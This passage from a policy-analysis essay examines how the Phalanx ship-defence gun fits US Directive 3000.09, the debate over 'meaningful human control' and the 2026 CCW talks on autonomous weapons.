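On one reading, the gun selects the aircraft, so the exemption applies with or without a pilot. The directive's examples of target groups, which include aircraft, tanks and vessels, fit this reading, though the directive does not call them materiel. The drafters also specified whether people had to be aboard the platforms that a weapon defends, and they could have done the same for its targets. The narrower reading relies on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to make senior officials examine any machine that selects people to kill, it makes little sense to ignore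 a pilot who will probably die with the aircraft.

The department probably intends the broader reading, since Horowitz lists aircraft among the threats Phalanx is meant to stop and still treats the gun as exempt. But the wording is ambiguous, as was the 2012 ban on "selecting humans as targets". Under the narrower reading, Phalanx could not reliably comply in automatic mode, because its limits on target speed cannot separate every jet from every missile.

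In the surface mode of Phalanx Block 1B, an operator currently decides whether to engage a small boat, which makes that use semi-autonomous. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon that also has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't cover the mount as a whole. Phalanx still needs the local-defence exemption for its automatic fire at air targets.

It is less clear how the policy would treat Phalanx if the Navy automated fire at boats as well. At 40 knots a boat needs three minutes to cover the last 3.7 km, so an attack by a single boat is hard to call time-critical, but one by a large group might count as a saturation attack. On the broader reading, the boats would count as materiel, even though the people in an open motorboat are at least as exposed as the hull. The Navy could therefore argue that automatic fire at a swarm of crewed boats needed no senior review. The directive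 cannot be the reason the Navy keeps an operator in charge of surface targets, because the Navy made that decision around 2000, about twelve years earlier.

### The claim that a human is always in the loop

Officials often describe US policy as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous functions.

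The directive contains no such statement. Horowitz writes that the words "human in the loop" were intentionally left out. The definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon also contradicts the official's claim, because such a weapon can select and engage targets without further input once activated. The Congressional Research Service describes this category as "human on the loop".

Horowitz attributes the confusion to two meanings of the phrase. In the operational sense, someone always authorises the use of force, approves the mission and sends the forces. In the tactical sense, a person approves each engagement. The official's claim is defensible in the operational sense, since an officer or operator has to put Phalanx into automatic mode, but it is wrong in the tactical sense, where Phalanx has been a counterexample since 1980. The government has written an explicit requirement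 elsewhere, in its 2022 nuclear policy, where it promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Horowitz's preferred term, "human judgment", describes automatic mode more accurately, though it can also make the mode sound safer than it is. He says crews have used Phalanx safely for decades but does not mention that its rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima in 1989.

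### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to adopt AI faster for national security. It ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable systems. It does not mention the senior review or the local-defence exemption. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, say that an update was already expected and that its substance was unknown.

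No new directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest that can be checked. There is also no public sign of a change to the exemption. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as pending. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported plans on 2 December for a new command to run the military's drone efforts, but did not mention a revised directive. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but that notice may not be public, so an unpublished revision remains possible.

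Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions a week after the memorandum (Gallego 2026). He first asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing friendly fire against US personnel. He also asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating systems to cause such incidents. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

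Phalanx rounds have hit two US ships and a US aircraft, which gives some support to Gallego's concern. But a stricter senior review might not have helped, because it does not apply to weapons used the way Phalanx is. For those weapons, protection against friendly fire has to come from testing, training and the rules for each exercise.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" also changed between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 version covers force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch warns that the new wording could leave out accidental harm from an attack on the right target, as happened on the Iwo Jima when the gun was firing at its intended drone. A department official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include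 unacceptable collateral damage, so the Iwo Jima's casualties would probably still count, but less directly than before.

Congress may add its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgment standard and the existing review into law, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. Such records from the Jarrett could have shown why its gun treated chaff as a missile.

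## Phalanx in the international debate on meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the debate about autonomous weapons usually focuses on "meaningful human control" rather than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Governments discuss the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Phalanx matters in these talks because many navies already use it, and any general rule on autonomous weapons has to allow, restrict or ban it.

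### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 in a paper on UK policy. In March of that year, a defence minister, Lord Astor, had already told the House of Lords that a few naval defensive systems could operate automatically, but that naval personnel would always set the parameters.

Article 36's later papers start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have real control either. In Phalanx's manual mode, the operator responds to a "recommend fire" signal. An operator who approves the signal without checking anything else would fail Article 36's test despite being in the loop.

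Other versions of meaningful human control require less at the moment of firing. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre called for proper testing and training, and for operators who make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether the use is lawful. A Phalanx crew can meet these requirements before any missile appears, because the relevant decision is the one to use the weapon.

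The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018. Under this test, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and at least one person must understand it well enough to bear responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to watch each engagement. USS Jarrett's Phalanx arguably failed the first condition when it fired at a chaff cloud in 1991, because nobody had a reason to destroy a friendly ship's decoys.

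Campaigners put more weight on what users know. The international coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control, and argues that nobody can be properly accountable without such control. Phalanx does fairly well on users' understanding because a crew can learn its three fixed tests of an object's movement. A crew would find it much harder to learn how a system trained on thousands of images will react to a new image.

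### Long service as an argument against a ban

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its definition included weapons with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The report discussed Phalanx as an automatic defence system and a possible step towards full autonomy. Human Rights Watch considered such systems less dangerous to civilians because they stay in place and destroy munitions, but it doubted that human supervision of them was effective and recommended further study.

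The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the case for a ban was weak. Existing air defences strengthen their argument. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) counts at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous weapons of this kind. A 2017 study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used a broader category and found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries. A ban based on a broad definition would therefore take working defences away from many of the states whose agreement it needs.

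This is a good argument against a total ban, but most current proposals are narrower. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly appealed for new rules. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), they did not seek a blanket ban, and their "moral red line" was the targeting of humans by machines. At the September talks, the Swiss delegate spoke of a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit certain systems and regulate others, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Under such an approach, the definition only determines which weapons the rules address, so it can cover Phalanx without outlawing it.

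States can also protect Phalanx by defining autonomous weapons narrowly. China's 2018 position paper reserved the term for weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started and that change their own behaviour through experience. Phalanx has an override and does not learn, so it falls well outside this definition, but so would almost every weapon that armies are likely to buy.

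The claim of decades of lawful use also needs qualifying, because the gun has spent most of its service on standby and has few confirmed combat engagements at sea. Its long career is good evidence that states accept a last-ditch gun on a warship, but weaker evidence that Phalanx selects targets reliably when friendly ships and aircraft are close by.

### The limits that make Phalanx acceptable

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states rule out autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the use of others. It proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which the weapons may be used, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also recommended that people supervise the weapons and be able to step in and switch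 them off.

Phalanx on a warship at sea satisfies most of these limits. It fires at objects within a few kilometres, usually far from civilians and with a crew aboard the ship. Anyone who holds the ICRC's view can accept the gun and still oppose a drone that searches a town for fighters, because the drone lacks the features that make Phalanx tolerable. By 2023 the CCW's expert group supported some of the same limits. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports the group's conclusion that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

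Phalanx fits limits on duration least well, because the crew can leave the gun in automatic mode for hours, even though a burst lasts only two or three seconds. Limits on area are also harder to meet on land, where C-RAM, the army version, defends bases that may have towns around them.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned two of the limits into draft text. One would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would exclude things that are military targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A weapon set to attack the bus might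 strike after the ordinary passengers have returned.

An anti-ship missile is about as clear a military objective by nature as exists. But Phalanx tests how an object moves, so the crew have to make sure that only military objects nearby are likely to move that way. They can do this in the open ocean during an attack. In a busy strait with airliners and civilian helicopters overhead, protecting civilian aircraft depends much more on the speed limits and the decision to leave standby.

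The ICRC's wording probably allows automatic fire at a piloted jet, since the gun's target profile is a fast, closing radar track and not a person. It is less clear whether the wording should allow this. According to a joint ICRC and SIPRI study quoted in the notes to the 2021 position, ethical concerns about targeting humans could also arise with "inhabited military targets", including aircraft. The word "materiel" in the US directive leaves the same question open.

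Both additions faced resistance. Earlier CCW drafts included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but it was no longer in the text by July 2026. The ICRC argued that the loss of this restriction, together with the lack of a ban on anti-personnel systems, significantly undermined the text. The change matters little for Phalanx, but far more for weapons whose users would like to cite Phalanx as a precedent.

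### Whether a few seconds of supervision count

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts criticise the precedent that air defence systems have set. They looked at 28 such systems and argued that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. In their view, states have come to treat this role as normal and acceptable without ever openly deciding to, which lowers the standard for all later weapons.

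Bode and Watts want operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's choice before it uses force. Phalanx's crew can meet the first condition through training. The other two are difficult to meet in the 8 to 19 seconds between radar lock and the first round.

Their main cases come from larger missile systems, including the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, and the American Patriot batteries that destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003. The parallel with a short-range gun is imperfect because those crews faced complicated displays and had longer to decide. But the shorter time also gives the gun's crew even less chance to question the computer's output.

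The claim about a lower standard is harder to test. The 2012 US directive treated weapons like Phalanx as an exception and required senior approval for most others, which suggests that its drafters did not see the gun as a model for all autonomous weapons. But the 2023 version extended the exception to uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This fits the gradual widening that Bode and Watts describe, though it is only one example.

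Defenders of these systems reply that people exercise control earlier. Lord Astor argued in 2013 that they do so by setting parameters, and Horowitz argues that a commander does so by authorising automatic mode. Türkiye took a similar position in September 2026, telling the CCW that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This argument is persuasive for a missile attack. A captain who expects missiles, knows where friendly aircraft are and chooses automatic mode has made a real decision about the use of force, with more information than an operator could gather in ten seconds.

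The decision to use automatic mode is sound only while its assumptions remain true. The Jarrett's crew had reason to set the gun to automatic during a war, but the setting did not account for a new development, a chaff cloud from a friendly battleship. Early control therefore depends on somebody watching for such changes and switching back to manual or standby when they happen. This task lasts minutes or hours, and people can do it much better than they can judge a single burst. A captain who selects automatic mode and then stops paying attention has given up most of the control that the defence relies on.

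### USS Gettysburg and the limits of human approval

If having only seconds to intervene gives a supervisor too little control, the obvious remedy is to make a person approve every shot. A useful test of that remedy is the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, as jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier group had been under Houthi attack, had destroyed two cruise missiles and two drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Both aviators survived.

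The cruiser reportedly used a Standard Missile-2, which has a far longer range than Phalanx, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Navy's investigation found that a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the carrier group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where crew members speak up when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake, contributed to the misidentification and to a near miss of a second jet. The published summary does not name the person who ordered the shot, but the finding about backup makes sense only if somebody made a decision that others should have challenged.

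A human decision evidently did not prevent this error. The aircraft was one of the group's own, on a refuelling mission, and its identity was available to people who could have passed it on. Human approval adds protection only if the approver has better information than the weapon and uses it, which the Yūgiri's gunnery officer did not do in 1996.

The case does not favour automatic mode either, because Phalanx cannot recognise a friendly jet. One shootdown is also not enough to judge how often requiring an operator's approval works. When an operator recognises a friendly aircraft and holds fire, there is no wreck to investigate and usually no news story.

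### The 2026 expert text applied to Phalanx

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) describes the report as an agreement among all 128 member states on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument, and France reminded the other delegations a day before its adoption that it was not a treaty.

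The table applies paragraph 25's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system to Phalanx. Aurel Sari's legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the paragraph's wording.

| Element of the description | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Weapons and technological components "operating together" | A gun, two radars and a computer on one mount |
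| Capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target | The computer tests each radar track, ranks the threats and fires |
| "In a way that results in loss of life" | Not usually against a missile, but possible against a crewed aircraft |
| Without intervention by a human operating the system | The crew give no further command after selecting the mode |

Only the words about loss of life leave much room for argument. A navy could say that its gun exists to destroy missiles, which have nobody aboard. Shortly before adoption, the chair told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, including the manner of engagement, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition. Phalanx therefore fits, because it is plainly capable of killing an aircrew, as the loss of the Intruder in 1996 showed.

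Phalanx still fits the description even though its crew chooses the settings. The chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system itself chooses. The description covers weapons that choose targets within a class. The US directive makes much the same distinction, and Phalanx counts as autonomous under both.

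Taken literally, the focus on capability also means that a Phalanx in manual mode may count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even when a person approves every burst, because it still has an automatic mode. Sari raises a related problem with networks. An earlier draft required "functionally integrated" components, but the final wording requires only that they operate together, so a ship's wider sensor network might count as part of the weapon whenever it can feed targets to the gun.

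Paragraph 25 does not exempt defensive systems. The chair stated that it does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms but not adopted them. An exemption for defence would depend on purpose, so the group in effect refused one, although the transcript does not record whether the proposals concerned air defence. Türkiye came closest to claiming an exemption when it put on record its understanding that the text allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". The other members have not endorsed this interpretation.

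Being covered would not make Phalanx illegal. The July draft, which the ICRC analysed, prohibited the use of systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Fixed rules help a navy meet the demand for predictability because a reviewer can read them. Traceability could be harder, given that the Jarrett's burst is still unexplained.

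Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating new law.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year.

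The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a single member can block them. At the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the majority kept weakening their proposal to win over Russia and the United States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". In the early hours of 21 November, after Russian objections, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped. Løvold favours a treaty and writes with evident frustration, but Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives the same outcome.

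States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but have not decided whether it will be binding. The work is due to continue to 2028.

For now, the general laws of war and each navy's own policy still govern the use of Phalanx, and the expert group's description creates no duty by itself. The United States operates the gun and can veto any CCW text, so a ban there is very unlikely. Supporters of binding rules may now take the question to another forum, where they could adopt a treaty without American consent. They would have to decide whether to include an exception for ship defence or rely on limits that a careful navy can already meet.
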